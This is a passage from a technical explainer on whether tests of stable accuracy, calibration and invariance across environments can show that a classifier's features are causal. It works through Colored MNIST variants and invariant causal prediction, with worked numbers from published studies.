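| 0.2 | 97% | 69% | 90% | 0.15 |
| 0.25 | 96% | 75% | 90% | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 50% | 99% | 90% | 0.30 |

The loss is defined as in the earlier two-bit example. Kamath and colleagues report 0.28 for the test environment, but their predictor gives 0.30 at a flip rate of 0.9 (0.28 fits a rate of 0.8). The best classifier that uses only shape has a loss of 0.18 in every environment, which is slightly worse than their predictor in training but much better once the colors reverse.

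This matters whenever people use the classifier's confidence as well as its answer. Suppose a company automatically accepts answers with confidence above 90% and sends the rest of the images to a person. At a flip rate of 0.2, it would accept 74% of the answers, and 97% of those would be right. At a flip rate of 0.9, it would accept 18%, and half of those would be right.

The single-feature test still works here, since color alone is right 80%, 75% and 10% of the time. But the combination of shape and color passes the accuracy test when it shouldn't. The loss reveals the problem, but it varies so much from image to image that detecting the small difference between the two training environments would take about 19,000 images in each. Comparing accuracy only on images where shape and color conflict would take about 3,600 images per environment, of which researchers would use the roughly one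 quarter that conflict. Testing color alone would take about 1,100.

A change in loss can also be misleading. In another example by Kamath and colleagues, a feature takes the values −1, 0 and 1, and the probability of each label given the feature is the same in every environment. The value 0 carries no information about the label and is more common in some environments than in others, so the loss and the overall accuracy change even though the feature is invariant. The accuracy at each value of the feature stays the same.

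### Calibration in every environment

Many classifiers produce a probability that can take thousands of values, so researchers can't easily list the values of the underlying features. They can group images by the probability instead. A classifier is *calibrated* if its probabilities match the actual frequencies. For example, of the images it gives a 90% probability of having label 1, 90% have label 1. Wald and colleagues propose checking calibration separately in every environment.

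They give the example of a classifier that predicts illness at two hospitals. Among patients it gives a 90% probability of being ill, 85% are ill at one hospital and 95% at the other. If the hospitals have equal numbers of such patients, the classifier looks perfectly calibrated on the pooled data. The difference between the hospitals suggests that the classifier relies on something whose link to the illness is unstable.

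Wald and colleagues prove that this check is closely tied to invariance. If a classifier is calibrated in every environment, images with a given output have the same probability of label 1 in all of them, so the output is invariant. Conversely, a classifier with an invariant output can be corrected so that it is calibrated in every environment. For example, if 80% of the images with an output of 0.9 have label 1 in every environment, the correction replaces 0.9 with 0.8. Correcting every output this way does not raise the average squared error.

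A common summary is the *expected calibration error*. Researchers divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins, often ten, and sort the images by the predicted probability of label 1. The error is then:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |s_b − p_b|

Here n_b is the number of images in bin b, N is the total number of images, s_b is the share of images in the bin that have label 1, and p_b is their average predicted probability. For the ordinary classifier in the example with 10% label noise, the error is about 0.011 in each training environment and 0.30 in the test environment. The error is zero on the pooled training data because, within each bin, the classifier's overconfidence in one environment cancels its underconfidence in the other. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier would show some error by chance, about 0.003 on 10,000 images for one that uses only shape.

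Using the probability of label 1 is important here. Many calibration measures, and the training penalty of Wald and colleagues, instead compare the classifier's confidence in whichever label it chose with how often it is right. In the example of grass and sand, the classifier is 75% confident about every photograph and right 75% of the time in both countries, so such a measure would show no error. Sorting by the probability of "cow" separates the two backgrounds and reveals an error of 15 points in each country.

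Like stable accuracy, calibration is not enough by itself to show that a model uses causal features, because a model that always predicts 50% is calibrated in every environment where the two labels are equally common.

Wald and colleagues tested the idea on Colored MNIST with 25% label noise. They trained 300 networks with different settings, 100 by ordinary training and 100 by each of two methods that encourage invariance. Calibration error on new images from the training environments correlated at −0.92 with accuracy on images with reversed colors. Choosing the network with the highest accuracy in the training environments gave 85.4% there and 11.0% on the reversed colors. Choosing the best-calibrated network among those that reached a minimum accuracy could raise accuracy on the reversed colors to 65.0%.

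That result depended on the minimum accuracy, which Wald and colleagues had to set below 75%, the accuracy of shape alone, because above that level the chosen networks relied increasingly on color. This threshold is known for Colored MNIST because of how the dataset was constructed, but nobody would know it in advance for real photographs.

The theoretical guarantee is also limited, because it assumes linear classifiers, features with Gaussian noise and unlimited data, and requires more than twice as many environments as spurious dimensions. In that setting, a classifier calibrated in every environment gives no weight to spurious features, except in rare configurations of the environments. In a talk about the same work, *On calibration and out-of-domain generalization*, Shalit (2022) listed nonlinear models and whether calibration is "a red herring here" among the open questions.

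### A goodness-of-fit test on Colored MNIST

Li and Xie (2025), in *Feature Matching Intervention*, use a standard statistical test to check whether a trained network has learned a spurious feature. They group images by the label the network chooses, and compare how often each true label occurs within a group in the training environment and in a new one. This is similar to measuring accuracy within each value of a feature, with the network's answer as the feature. The test statistic is:

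χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

The sum runs over the true labels. The expected counts come from the training environment and the observed counts from the new one.

Suppose a network labels images only by their color and was trained on images with a flip rate of 0.1. Of 200 images that it labels 0, about 180 will have a true label of 0 and 20 a true label of 1. At a flip rate of 0.9, the counts would be about 20 and 180. The chi-squared statistic would then be about 1,420, far above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level.

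Li and Xie ran this test with 200 images and repeated it ten times. An ordinarily trained network failed at a flip rate of 0.9. Its p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if its true accuracy had not changed, was close to zero. A network trained by their method, which rebalances the data so that the first network's answers no longer predict the label, passed with p-values above 0.05. So did an ordinary network trained on a mixture of images with flip rates of 0.2 and 0.9, in which color barely predicts the label.

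The rejection is convincing, but the passes are weaker evidence. With 200 images per environment and an accuracy near 75%, the 90% interval for a change in accuracy extends about 7 percentage points either way. Li and Xie nevertheless treat a non-significant result as a sign that the network has learned the causal feature.

Two of their other comparisons show why this is risky. In one, they trained a network at a flip rate of 0.8 and evaluated it at 0.7, and the test did not reject what it had learned. At a flip rate of 0.8, most digits have the "wrong" color, so a network can get 80% of the labels right by reversing the color rule. Its accuracy would fall to 70% in the new environment. A comparison of two samples of 200 images would miss a drop that large about a third of the time.

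In the other comparison, the flip rate was 0.6 in training and 0.4 in the new environment, and again the test found no difference in accuracy. More images might not have helped, because shape predicts the label better than color at both rates. A network that recognizes the digits well will therefore predict the label indicated by shape and be right 75% of the time in both environments, even though color still affects its confidence. The test uses only the predicted labels, so it can't detect that effect. It would also pass the ordinary classifier in the example with 10% label noise, however many images the researchers collected.

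## Why a feature can pass without being a cause

Under the assumptions set out earlier, a cause predicts the label in the same way in every environment. The accuracy test relies on the reverse claim, that a feature with stable predictions is a cause, which doesn't follow. Bühlmann describes this as an identifiability problem, because other sets of features can be as stable as the true causes, and we usually can't tell them from the causes without a great many environments or special assumptions about the data. A *false pass* is a non-causal feature with stable accuracy.

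### Invariant causal prediction

Invariant causal prediction, the method of Peters and colleagues, deals with this problem by naming a feature only if no stable set can do without it:

1. List every set of candidate features, including the empty set, which contains none.
2. For each set, test whether the probability of each label, given the features in the set, is the same in every environment. The set passes unless the test rejects this at a chosen significance level α, such as 5%.
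3. Keep only the features that belong to every set that passes.

If S* is the set of true causes and Ŝ is the method's answer, the limit on false causes described earlier is:

P(Ŝ contains only features in S*) ≥ P(S* passes) ≥ 1 − α

Li and Goeman (2026), in *On the error control of invariant causal prediction*, restate the third step. The method names a feature if every set without it fails, so the feature's p-value is the largest p-value among those sets. The two papers differ only when no set passes. In that case, Peters and colleagues name no causes, while Li and Goeman keep every candidate because no passing set excludes any of them.

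The empty set passes whenever the labels occur in the same proportions in every environment. The method then identifies no causes, because the empty set contains no features. Peters and colleagues point out that the search can stop as soon as this happens. With only one environment, the empty set always passes, apart from sampling error.

Peters and colleagues suggest shortening long searches by limiting the size of the sets or by first screening the features with an ordinary regression. If the screening misses a true cause at most 5% of the time, the chance of naming a false cause is at most 10% instead of 5%.

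### The result on Colored MNIST

The two-bit version of Colored MNIST has only four sets to test. For each set, the table gives the probability of label 1 for one kind of image in the two training environments.

| Set of features | Images | Color flip rate 0.2 | Color flip rate 0.1 | Does the set pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | All | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| Shape | Digits 5 to 9 | 75% | 75% | Yes |
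| Color | Red digits | 80% | 90% | No |
| Shape and color | Green digits 5 to 9 | 43% | 25% | No |

The empty set and the shape set both pass but share no feature, so the method identifies no cause, although we know from the recipe that shape is one. More images wouldn't change this, and neither would adding the test environment, because half its labels are also 1. When Kamath and colleagues allow every color flip rate between 0 and 1, they likewise find only two invariant predictors, a constant and one that depends on shape alone.

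With real samples, a test at the 5% level would reject the empty set by chance in about one run in twenty, and the method would then usually select shape.

To choose shape on purpose, we need a further rule, such as taking the most predictive set that passes. Shape is right 75% of the time and the empty set 50%, so this rule selects shape. Arjovsky and colleagues include the same preference in their training method, which minimizes loss among invariant predictors. Requiring a feature to beat a constant guess also selects shape here. But neither rule limits the chance of naming a false cause.

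### Environments that would let the method name shape

Peters and colleagues note that disturbing an effect of the label can only rule out that effect as a cause. Color is an effect of the label, so changing the color flip rate can only rule out color. To identify shape as a cause, the method needs an environment with a different mix of digits.

Suppose 80% of the digits in a second environment are 5 to 9, compared with 50% in the first, and the label noise stays at 25%. The share of images with label 1 rises from 50% to 65% (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25). The empty set now fails, and about 170 images per environment would be enough to detect the change with 80% power. Shape still passes, because a 7 has a 75% chance of having label 1 in both environments.

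The extra images have to be chosen by digit, not by label. Choosing more images with label 1 would change the probability that a 7 has that label, so shape would fail too. The share of digits from 5 to 9 also has to change. Adding 7s and removing the same number of 8s would leave the labels balanced, so the empty set of features would still pass.

| What differs between the two environments | Sets that pass | Cause that the method names | Most predictive set that passes |
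|---|---|---|---|
| Color flip rate (0.2 and 0.1) | Empty; shape | None | Shape |
| Share of digits 5 to 9 (50% and 80%) | Shape; shape and color | Shape | Shape and color |
| Both | Shape | Shape | Shape |

In the middle row, the color flip rate is 0.2 in both environments. Color alone fails because label 1 has become more common, which raises the probability of label 1 for a red digit from 80% to 88%. Shape and color together pass because neither one's link to the label has changed. Invariant causal prediction still selects only shape, since it is the only feature in both sets that pass.

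The other rules do worse in that row. The most predictive set includes color, and the best classifier that uses both features always follows color. Comparing accuracies also fails, because color is right 80% of the time in both environments and would count as causal. Invariant causal prediction therefore benefits most from an environment that changes the digits, while the accuracy test needs one that changes the colors, so it is safest to have both.

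Peters and colleagues prove a more general result for linear models with Gaussian noise. With unlimited data, the method finds every cause if, for each variable other than the outcome, some environment disturbs that variable alone. In some causal structures, disturbing a single cause is enough.

Invariant causal prediction is cautious when data are limited. In simulations with 1,000 datasets in each of 100 settings, it kept the rate of false causes to about 5% or less, while the rate for every other method tested reached 40% or more in some settings. But it was the best method for recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 of the 100 settings, while a method that relies on non-Gaussian noise was best in 54.

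The method was similarly conservative in an experiment on yeast. Peters and colleagues had measurements of 6,170 genes from 160 samples of ordinary yeast and 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene, and they treated the two groups as two environments. For each gene they preselected ten possible causes and tested sets of up to three, which meant 176 sets instead of all 1,024. Bühlmann reports that the method found only eight significant causal links, and that deleting the supposed cause had a strong effect in six of them. That success rate is good, but the method must have missed a great many links.

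### Why the data cannot show the direction

There is good reason for the method not to identify shape as a cause in the original Colored MNIST because, as noted earlier, the two-bit data are the same whether the digit or the label is drawn first. If the label is drawn first, a coin toss picks it and a digit from the matching group follows 75% of the time, so shape is an effect of the label.

Digits from 5 to 9 with label 1, for example, make up 37.5% of the images under either process (0.5 × 0.75). Color depends only on the label in both, so the probabilities match for every combination:

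P(shape) × P(label | shape) × P(color | label) = P(label) × P(shape | label) × P(color | label)

This holds in all three environments, since only the last factor changes. No test of these three variables can tell the processes apart, however many images it uses and whether it compares accuracy, loss or calibration. Calling shape a cause would be correct under the first process but false under the second, so the only way to avoid naming a false cause under both is to name no cause.

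Madaleno, Sand and colleagues (2025) state in *Bayesian Hierarchical Invariant Prediction* that, without special assumptions, observational data can narrow down a causal diagram only to a *Markov equivalence class*, a group of diagrams that imply the same independences between variables. The diagrams "shape → label → color" and "shape ← label → color" belong to the same class, because both imply only that shape and color are independent once we know the label.

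An environment with more digits from 5 to 9 can separate the two processes only if we assume, as invariant causal prediction does, that the environment never acts on the label directly. In the second process, the label comes first and nothing in the model causes it, so its proportions can change only if the environment acts on it directly. If the share of label 1 rises from 50% to 65% while the link from shape to label stays the same, the method can therefore rule out the second process.

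Madaleno and colleagues propose a more decisive method. It fits one regression with all the features and lets each weight vary between environments. A feature counts as a cause if its weight is clearly different from zero and nearly the same in every environment. In a logistic regression on the two bits, coded as −1 and 1, the weight of shape is 1.10 in both training environments, while the weight of color rises from 1.39 to 2.20. With enough data, this method should identify shape as a cause. But both processes produce identical data, so the method would give the same result under either one, and under the second process that result would be wrong.

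### Effects of the label that no environment disturbs

Wald and colleagues distinguish between causes of the label, effects whose link to the label stays the same across environments, and effects whose link changes. In their example, a classifier predicts lung cancer from health records at several hospitals. Smoking is a cause. An infection visible on a chest X-ray is an effect of the disease that looks the same at every hospital, while technicians' marks on the X-rays can vary between hospitals.

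In the paper, a feature is spurious only if its relation to the label depends on the environment, so the infection counts as "non-spurious". If "spurious" instead means any feature that predicts the label without helping to determine it, the infection is spurious but wrongly passes the test because its accuracy is stable.

Even an undisturbed effect is invariant only if the label is equally common in every environment. Wald and colleagues hold that rate constant in the part of their theory that includes such effects, but real hospitals could have different cancer rates because their patients' smoking habits differ. Suppose the infection appears in 80% of patients with cancer and 10% of those without. At a hospital where 10% of patients have cancer, a patient with the infection has a 47% chance of having cancer. At a hospital where 20% have cancer, the chance is 67%.

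This change would barely affect the accuracy test. The rule "infection means cancer" is right 89% of the time at the first hospital and 88% at the second, a difference within a 2-point margin. With enough patients, a test of invariance would detect the change from 47% to 67%.

The same thing can happen with digits. Suppose the annotation software stamps a small mark in the corner of images with label 1, and its presence or absence matches the label 90% of the time in every environment. The mark is an effect of the label, so adding one by hand would not change the label. Yet its accuracy is stable and 15 points higher than that of shape. A developer who took the most predictive stable feature would choose the mark, and the classifier would fail as soon as somebody changed how the software stamps images.

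If the share of digits from 5 to 9 were raised to 80%, a test of invariance would reject the mark, because the probability of label 1 would rise from 90% to 94% for images with a mark and from 10% to 17% for those without. The mark's accuracy would stay at 90%, so comparing accuracies would still miss the change. Invariant causal prediction would select only shape, since every set of features that passes the test would include it.

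Whether a stable effect is a problem depends on the purpose. An infection that looks the same at every hospital helps with diagnosis, and Wald and colleagues want a classifier to be able to use it. But the infection's stability doesn't show that treating it would prevent the cancer.

### Features that travel with the cause

A feature can also pass because it tends to occur with the cause. In a typical set of digits, 0, 6, 8 and 9 contain a closed loop. Three of these are in the group from 5 to 9, so a rule could predict label 1 for digits with a loop and label 0 for the rest. If all ten digits are equally common, this rule picks the right group for seven of them (1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 9). With 25% label noise, it predicts the label correctly 60% of the time.

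A rule that predicts the label from whether the digit has a loop is equally accurate in all three environments of Colored MNIST, because they contain the same mix of digits. It also beats a constant guess, so the loop would count as causal. But Colored MNIST assigns labels using the digit's identity, and an 8 whose writer left a gap in the loop gets its label in the same way as any other 8. If 0s became twice as common and the other digits proportionally less common, the loop rule's accuracy would fall to 56%, while the accuracy of a rule based on shape would stay at 75%.

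If two parts of a stroke always appear together, changing the mix of digits can't separate them. Both parts have the same accuracy in every environment, even if only one is a cause. Invariant causal prediction identifies neither as a cause, because one passing set can contain only the first part and another only the second. Li and Goeman note that the method may identify few or no causes even when features are highly but not perfectly correlated, as the two child death rates were in the study of birth rates.

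The method can still give partial information in such cases through *defining sets*, an idea from Heinze-Deml and colleagues that Li and Goeman describe. A defining set is the smallest set guaranteed, at the chosen confidence level, to contain at least one true cause. The two parts of the stroke could together form such a set.

Li and Goeman extend this to any group of features a user chooses, calculating a lower bound on the number of true causes in the group. One such bound is the smallest number of the group's features that appear in any passing set. Since the set of true causes is very likely to pass, the group is very likely to contain at least that many causes.

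In one example with ten simulated variables, eight were causes. At a significance level of 20%, the original method identified only variable 4 as a cause. The new bound showed, with 80% confidence, that at least three of variables 1, 4, 6 and 9 were causes. This was correct, as only variable 6 was not a cause, but the bound doesn't identify which ones are.

They also offer a less strict guarantee, which limits the expected share of false causes among the named variables. In the same example, this allowed them to name seven variables, two of which were not causes. Neither extension would help with the original Colored MNIST, because the empty set passes there and the lower bound is therefore zero for every group of features.

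### What "causal" means for an image label

So far, shape has counted as a cause because the recipe computes the label from the digit. But that digit is the one MNIST records for each image, and researchers disagree about whether the image causes such a record.

In a dialogue at the end of Arjovsky and colleagues' paper, two fictional students discuss whether an image causes its label. One recalls a lecture in which the researcher Bernhard Schölkopf described digit recognition as "anticausal" because the writer had a digit in mind, and the pixels are an effect of that idea. The other replies that most image classification is causal because a classifier predicts what people wrote down after looking at the image, so the annotation is an effect of the pixels.

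The two views concern different labels. If the label is the digit that an annotator saw, the shape in the image is a cause of it, because editing a 1 into a 7 would change what the annotator writes down. The same edit can't change what the writer meant, so if the label is the intended digit, no property of the image is a cause of it.

What stable accuracy can show depends on whether the labels are the digits annotators read or the digits writers intended. With annotators' labels, it is evidence that shape is one of the properties they respond to, subject to the false passes described above. We expect the relation between shape and label to hold for new writers too, provided that the annotators follow the same rules. With intended digits, shape is an effect of the label, and its stable accuracy shows only that the writers in these environments formed their digits in similar ways. Some people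 write a 1 with a long upstroke that others would read as a 7. In an environment with many such writers, that shape would more often mean a 1, and a shape rule could become less accurate.

The second student also argues that when annotation is nearly deterministic and works the same way everywhere, the probability of each label given the whole image is invariant. Ordinary training then has a good chance of working. But this invariance would not show that every feature in the image is a cause, as the selection variant of Colored MNIST demonstrated.

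The students agree that some labels don't come from the image, and give the example of an X-ray labeled with a tumor biopsy result. A shadow on the X-ray can be a cause of a radiologist's written opinion, but it is an effect of the tumor that the biopsy detects. Removing the shadow from the picture could change the opinion but not the biopsy result. A developer therefore needs to know where the labels came from before calling a stable feature a cause.

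The dispute would disappear under the simpler definition, which counts any correlation that holds in both training and testing as causal. Arjovsky and colleagues treat invariance as the main feature of causation, though they don't go quite that far. They point to the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature. It holds across experimental conditions, although it is hard to say which quantity causes which.

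If we define a causal feature as one whose link to the label is stable across environments, the loop, the annotation mark and the infection would all be causal as long as their links held. But we could then call a feature causal without knowing what would happen if somebody changed it, and whether it counted as causal could change with each new environment.

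## Why a causal feature can fail

A causal feature's accuracy can vary across environments, and the test then wrongly classifies the feature as spurious. A feature's accuracy changes if some kinds of image become more common, or if the feature predicts the label better or worse for images of the same kind. Either can happen while the feature still helps determine the label.

### Changed label noise

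Suppose the annotators in one environment are more careful, so label noise there falls from 25% to 15%. A rule based on digit shape is then right 85% of the time in that environment and 75% in the other. The best rule is the same in both, because a 7 is still more likely to have label 1 than label 0. But shape's accuracy differs by 10 points between the environments, so shape counts as spurious under the accuracy-stability criterion.

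Color can pass the test at the same time, because its accuracy depends only on the color flip rate. If that rate is 0.2 in both environments, color predicts the label correctly 80% of the time in both, and the test misclassifies both features.

When the label is 0 or 1, a change in label noise breaks the validity conditions for environments. For numerical labels, Arjovsky and colleagues deliberately allow it, because noise levels vary in real problems and don't affect the best prediction. In their example, where X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, extra noise doubles the error of the causal rule. But a rule that predicts Y equals X₂ has an error of 1 in both environments, because X₂ is Y plus noise with variance 1. Comparing errors across environments would therefore favor X₂, the effect, over X₁, the cause.

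*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), which proposes training models to have equal loss in every environment, analyzes a more general version. Let Y be a times X₁ plus noise, and X₂ be b times Y plus noise. If a model predicts Y as αX₁ + βX₂, its average squared error is:

(α + a(βb − 1))²σ₁² + (βb − 1)²σ_Y² + β²σ₂²

Here σ₁² is the variance of X₁, and σ_Y² and σ₂² are the variances of the noise in Y and X₂. If only σ₂² differs between environments, the error stays constant only if β = 0, so the model uses the cause alone. If only σ_Y² differs, the error stays constant only if β = 1/b. The best α is then 0, so the model uses the effect alone.

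The experiments in that paper show the same weakness. In one setup, the average squared error in the weights of the non-causal variables was 0.008 when the noise in those variables differed between environments, but 19.2 when the noise in the label differed. The corresponding errors for invariant risk minimization were 0.001 and 0.10.

Accuracy alone can't show whether label noise has changed. A feature that matches the label in 75% of images in one environment and 85% in another could be a causal feature with changing label noise, or a spurious feature with flip rates of 0.25 and 0.15. Careful annotators can distinguish the two cases by relabeling a sample from each environment. On the corrected labels, a perfect shape rule would be right 100% of the time in both environments, while color would be right 65% of the time in the first and 71% in the second.

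A cheaper check is to have two people label the same images independently. If each mislabels a random 25% of the images, they will agree on 62.5% of all the images. If each mislabels 15%, they will agree on 74.5%.

### A different mix of cases

Suppose a classifier that uses only shape is right on 95% of easy digits and 70% of hard ones, such as those with smudged or broken strokes. In an environment where 80% of the digits are easy, its accuracy is 90% (0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70). Where only 20% are easy, its accuracy is 75%. Shape appears much less reliable in the second environment, even though the classifier's accuracy on each kind of digit is unchanged.

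Measuring accuracy separately for easy and hard digits reveals the cause. The groups must be based on a property such as blur or object size, rather than on the classifier's own mistakes. If "hard" meant "misclassified", accuracy would be 100% for easy digits and 0% for hard ones in every environment, whatever had changed.

When there are too many kinds of image to list, researchers can use a method from Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. With equal numbers of images from two environments, it works as follows:

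1. Train an extra classifier to predict which environment an image came from.
2. Weight each image by the estimated probability that it came from the other environment. Kinds of image that are common in both then count the most.
3. Calculate the weighted accuracy in each environment.
4. Attribute any difference between the weighted accuracies to a changed relation between the features and the label, and the rest of the change to the mix of images.

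In the example, easy digits from the first environment get a weight of 0.2 and hard ones get 0.8, and the weights are reversed in the second environment. After weighting, both samples are half easy and half hard, and accuracy is 82.5% in each, so the whole 15-point drop comes from the different mix of easy and hard digits.

Cai and colleagues applied the method to a network that classifies land use in satellite images. The network was trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onward, which had a different mix of regions. Accuracy fell by 7.4 points. The change in the mix accounted for the whole drop, and the estimated effect of a changed relation between images and land use was −0.04 points, with a standard error of 0.40.

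They also examined a network trained to represent images from both periods in the same way. Its accuracy fell by a similar amount, 7.0 points, but 5.3 of those points came from a change in the relation between features and labels. The networks faced the same change in the images, so the diagnosis depends on which features researchers use to describe the images.

### Changed class balance

A classifier often recognizes one class better than the other. Suppose a shape rule correctly labels 95% of cows and 75% of camels. Its accuracy is 85% where half the animals are cows, 93% where 90% are cows and 77% where 10% are. The general formula is:

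accuracy = 75% + 20% × (share of cows)

*Elaboration on Two Points* describes cost curves, which plot a classifier's expected cost against the class frequencies and the costs of different mistakes. Each classifier's curve is a straight line. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the line is flat only when the classifier is equally accurate on both classes.

Measuring accuracy separately for cows and camels reveals this false alarm, because the two accuracies stay at 95% and 75% across environments. But this check assumes that the environments differ because somebody selected images by their label. If the causes have instead become more or less common, the check can also produce a false alarm.

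In Colored MNIST, shape starts out 75% accurate for each digit group and each label. The share of images with label 1 could then rise from 50% to 65%, either because 80% of the digits are now 5 to 9 or because somebody has added images with label 1.

| Reason for the change | All images | Digits 5 to 9 | Digits 0 to 4 | Label 1 | Label 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More digits from 5 to 9 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 92% | 43% |
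| Selection by label | 75% | 85% | 62% | 75% | 75% |

If accuracy is stable within each digit group, the environment probably changed the digits. If it is stable within each label, the environment probably changed the labels directly.

### Invariance without stable accuracy

Accuracy can be stable when the relation between feature and label is not, as in the photographs of grass and sand. The opposite happens in the full example by Kamath and colleagues, which has two features, X₁ and X₂, that each take the values −1, 0 and 1. Both have an invariant relation to the label, but only X₁ has stable performance.

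For either feature, the probability of the positive label is 35% at −1, 50% at 0 and 65% at 1 in every environment. The three values of X₁ are always equally common. The share of zeros in X₂ is 1/3 + 2θ, where θ varies by environment between −1/6 and 1/3.

The table gives the accuracy and squared loss of the best rule for each feature. Each rule guesses when its feature is zero. The squared loss is 0.47 for X₁ and 0.47 + 0.09θ for X₂.

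| θ | Share of zeros in X₂ | Accuracy, X₁ | Accuracy, X₂ | Loss, X₁ | Loss, X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 13% | 60% | 63% | 0.470 | 0.461 |
| 0.1 | 53% | 60% | 57% | 0.470 | 0.479 |
| 0.3 | 93% | 60% | 51% | 0.470 | 0.497 |

The accuracy test would reject X₂, while a test of invariance would accept both features. The example doesn't specify which features are causes, so it can't show which test is right about causation. Rejecting X₂ is still useful for prediction. If θ is negative in all the training environments, X₂ has the lower loss in each of them, and a developer who picks the best invariant predictor will choose it, even though it is barely better than chance when θ is 0.3.

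Kamath and colleagues note that this problem would disappear if the feature and the label had to have the same joint distribution in every environment. But no feature can meet that requirement if label frequencies differ between environments, so they consider it too strict for some tasks.

### A cause whose effect changes

In the false alarms so far, the feature affects the label in the same way everywhere, apart from label noise. Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, study environments that change the effect itself. In their version of Colored MNIST, color does affect the label, but by a different amount in each environment.

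The task uses parity, meaning whether a digit is even or odd, instead of the usual two digit groups. Call the two colors red and green. In every environment, 62.5% of even digits and 37.5% of odd digits are red. The label then depends on both parity and color:

| Digit | Probability of label 1 if red | Probability of label 1 if green |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.75 + r | 0.75 − r |
| Odd | 0.25 + r | 0.25 − r |

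The number r sets the strength and direction of color's effect. It is 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 in the three training environments. The test environments include one where r is 0 and three where it is negative, meaning red makes label 1 less likely.

Under the recipe, parity alone is right in 75 + 25r percent of images, and color alone is right in 56.25 + 100r percent.

| Environment | Parity alone | Color alone |
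|---|---|---|
| Training, r = 0.10 | 77.5% | 66.3% |
| Training, r = 0.15 | 78.8% | 71.3% |
| Training, r = 0.20 | 80.0% | 76.3% |
| Test, r = 0 | 75.0% | 56.3% |
| Test, r = −0.20 | 70.0% | 36.3% |

The accuracy of predicting the label from color varies by 10 points across the training environments, so color counts as spurious. If the test allows a variation of only 2 points, parity also counts as spurious, even though its own effect on the label is the same in every environment. This happens because even digits are more often red, so a rule based on parity also picks up some of color's changing effect.

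The test wrongly classifies color as spurious, even though color affects the label. At an r of 0.20, changing an even digit from red to green before it gets its label would lower the probability of label 1 from 95% to 55%. The classification is still a correct warning about prediction, because a color rule learned in training would be wrong most of the time once the effect reversed. The test has no separate category for a cause whose effect changes.

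Slavutsky and Blei argue that a classifier should sometimes keep such a feature. In their example, hospitals diagnose pneumonia by different criteria, so in general no feature of an X-ray can have the same relation to the diagnosis at every hospital. Looking for an invariant feature might then throw away useful information. Their proposed model adds a random shift to the network's score, the same for every image from one environment. To predict in a new environment, it averages over the possible shifts.

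On the colored digits, this model came closer to the best possible accuracy than ordinary training, invariant risk minimization and two other methods in every test environment. These accuracies don't establish Slavutsky and Blei's conclusion that the model retained useful information about color. At every value of r they used, the more likely label depends only on parity, so a classifier that read the digits perfectly and ignored color would also achieve the best possible accuracy. Color could improve the predicted probabilities, but accuracy doesn't measure those.

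The model's shift also doesn't match how this dataset changes. A larger r makes label 1 more likely for red digits and less likely for green ones, but the shift moves both probabilities in the same direction. A simulation with numerical data is better evidence for the method. In that simulation, the environment added the same amount to every outcome, and the model's loss was close to the best possible.

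*Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift* (2026) proves that nobody can detect a changed mechanism from unlabeled images if the change affects only what the labels mean, because the images look the same before and after it. One way to check for such a change is to have the annotators from both environments label the same images. If one group labels buffalo as "cow" and the other doesn't, the labeling rule differs.

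To distinguish a spurious color from a cause with a changing effect, researchers would have to repaint some images before labeling them. Repainting wouldn't change the labels in the original Colored MNIST, because they come from the digit, but it would often change them in Slavutsky and Blei's version.

A mechanism can appear to change when it hasn't, because a cause is missing from the data. Cai and colleagues trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia and deliberately omitted education. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. They attributed 6.3 points of the drop to a change in the relation between the model's inputs and employment. When they added education and trained a new model on West Virginia data, its accuracy in Maryland was 70%.

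### Remedies and their costs

If label noise differs between environments, researchers can compare a feature's accuracy with the best achievable in each one. With 25% and 15% noise, shape would score 75% and 85%, the best achievable in each environment, so it would pass this test. Arjovsky and colleagues discuss a similar idea, subtracting a baseline from the error in each environment so that noisy environments don't dominate.

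But "best achievable" can mean several things, and some of them defeat the purpose of the test. The table shows how far each feature falls short of three possible benchmarks in the two original Colored MNIST training environments. Shape is 75% accurate in both environments, while color is 80% accurate in one and 90% in the other.

| Benchmark | Shortfall of shape, in points | Shortfall of color, in points |
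|---|---|---|
| Best rule using the same feature | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Best rule using shape and color | 5 / 15 | 0 / 0 |
| Share of labels not flipped by noise | 0 / 0 | −5 / −15 |

Only the last benchmark classifies both features correctly. Color passes the first, and shape fails the second along with color. Using the last benchmark requires estimating how noisy the labels are, which usually means relabeling images. With 1,000 relabeled images per environment, an estimate of 25% noise has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points.

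Using the variance of the label as the baseline requires no relabeling, but it may not work. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports that subtracting it didn't solve the problem and made results worse when label noise was constant. The example by Arjovsky and colleagues suggests one reason. The variance of Y includes variation that X₁ can predict, so it is 20 in one environment and 40 in the other. Subtracting it from the causal rule's errors of 10 and 20 leaves −10 and −20, which are still unequal.

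When the mix of cases changes between environments, researchers can compare accuracy within matched groups, such as easy digits with easy digits. The results are easy to interpret, but someone has to define the groups, and each group needs enough images. Showing that 70% accuracy on hard digits is stable within 2 points takes about 9,000 hard digits per environment. If only 20% of the digits are hard, researchers must collect 45,000 digits per environment to get that many.

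A causal feature can also fail the test if researchers match images on the wrong feature. If they matched Colored MNIST images on color as well as shape, the shape rule's accuracy on green digits from 5 to 9 would be 43% in one training environment and 25% in the other. Color is an effect of the label and follows it more closely in one environment than in the other, so the shape rule's accuracy among images of the same color also differs between environments.

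Reweighting to a common mix avoids splitting the data into many small groups. When the class balance changes, researchers can give cows and camels equal total weight, which makes the shape rule 85% accurate in every country. When the mix changes in other ways, they can use the method of Cai and colleagues. But uneven weights reduce precision. In the example of easy and hard digits, 10,000 weighted images would be about as informative as 6,400 unweighted ones.

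The method of Cai and colleagues also compares only two environments at a time and depends on how well the extra classifier estimates the weights. The environments must also overlap somewhat. If one contained only easy digits and the other only hard ones, no weighting could make them comparable.

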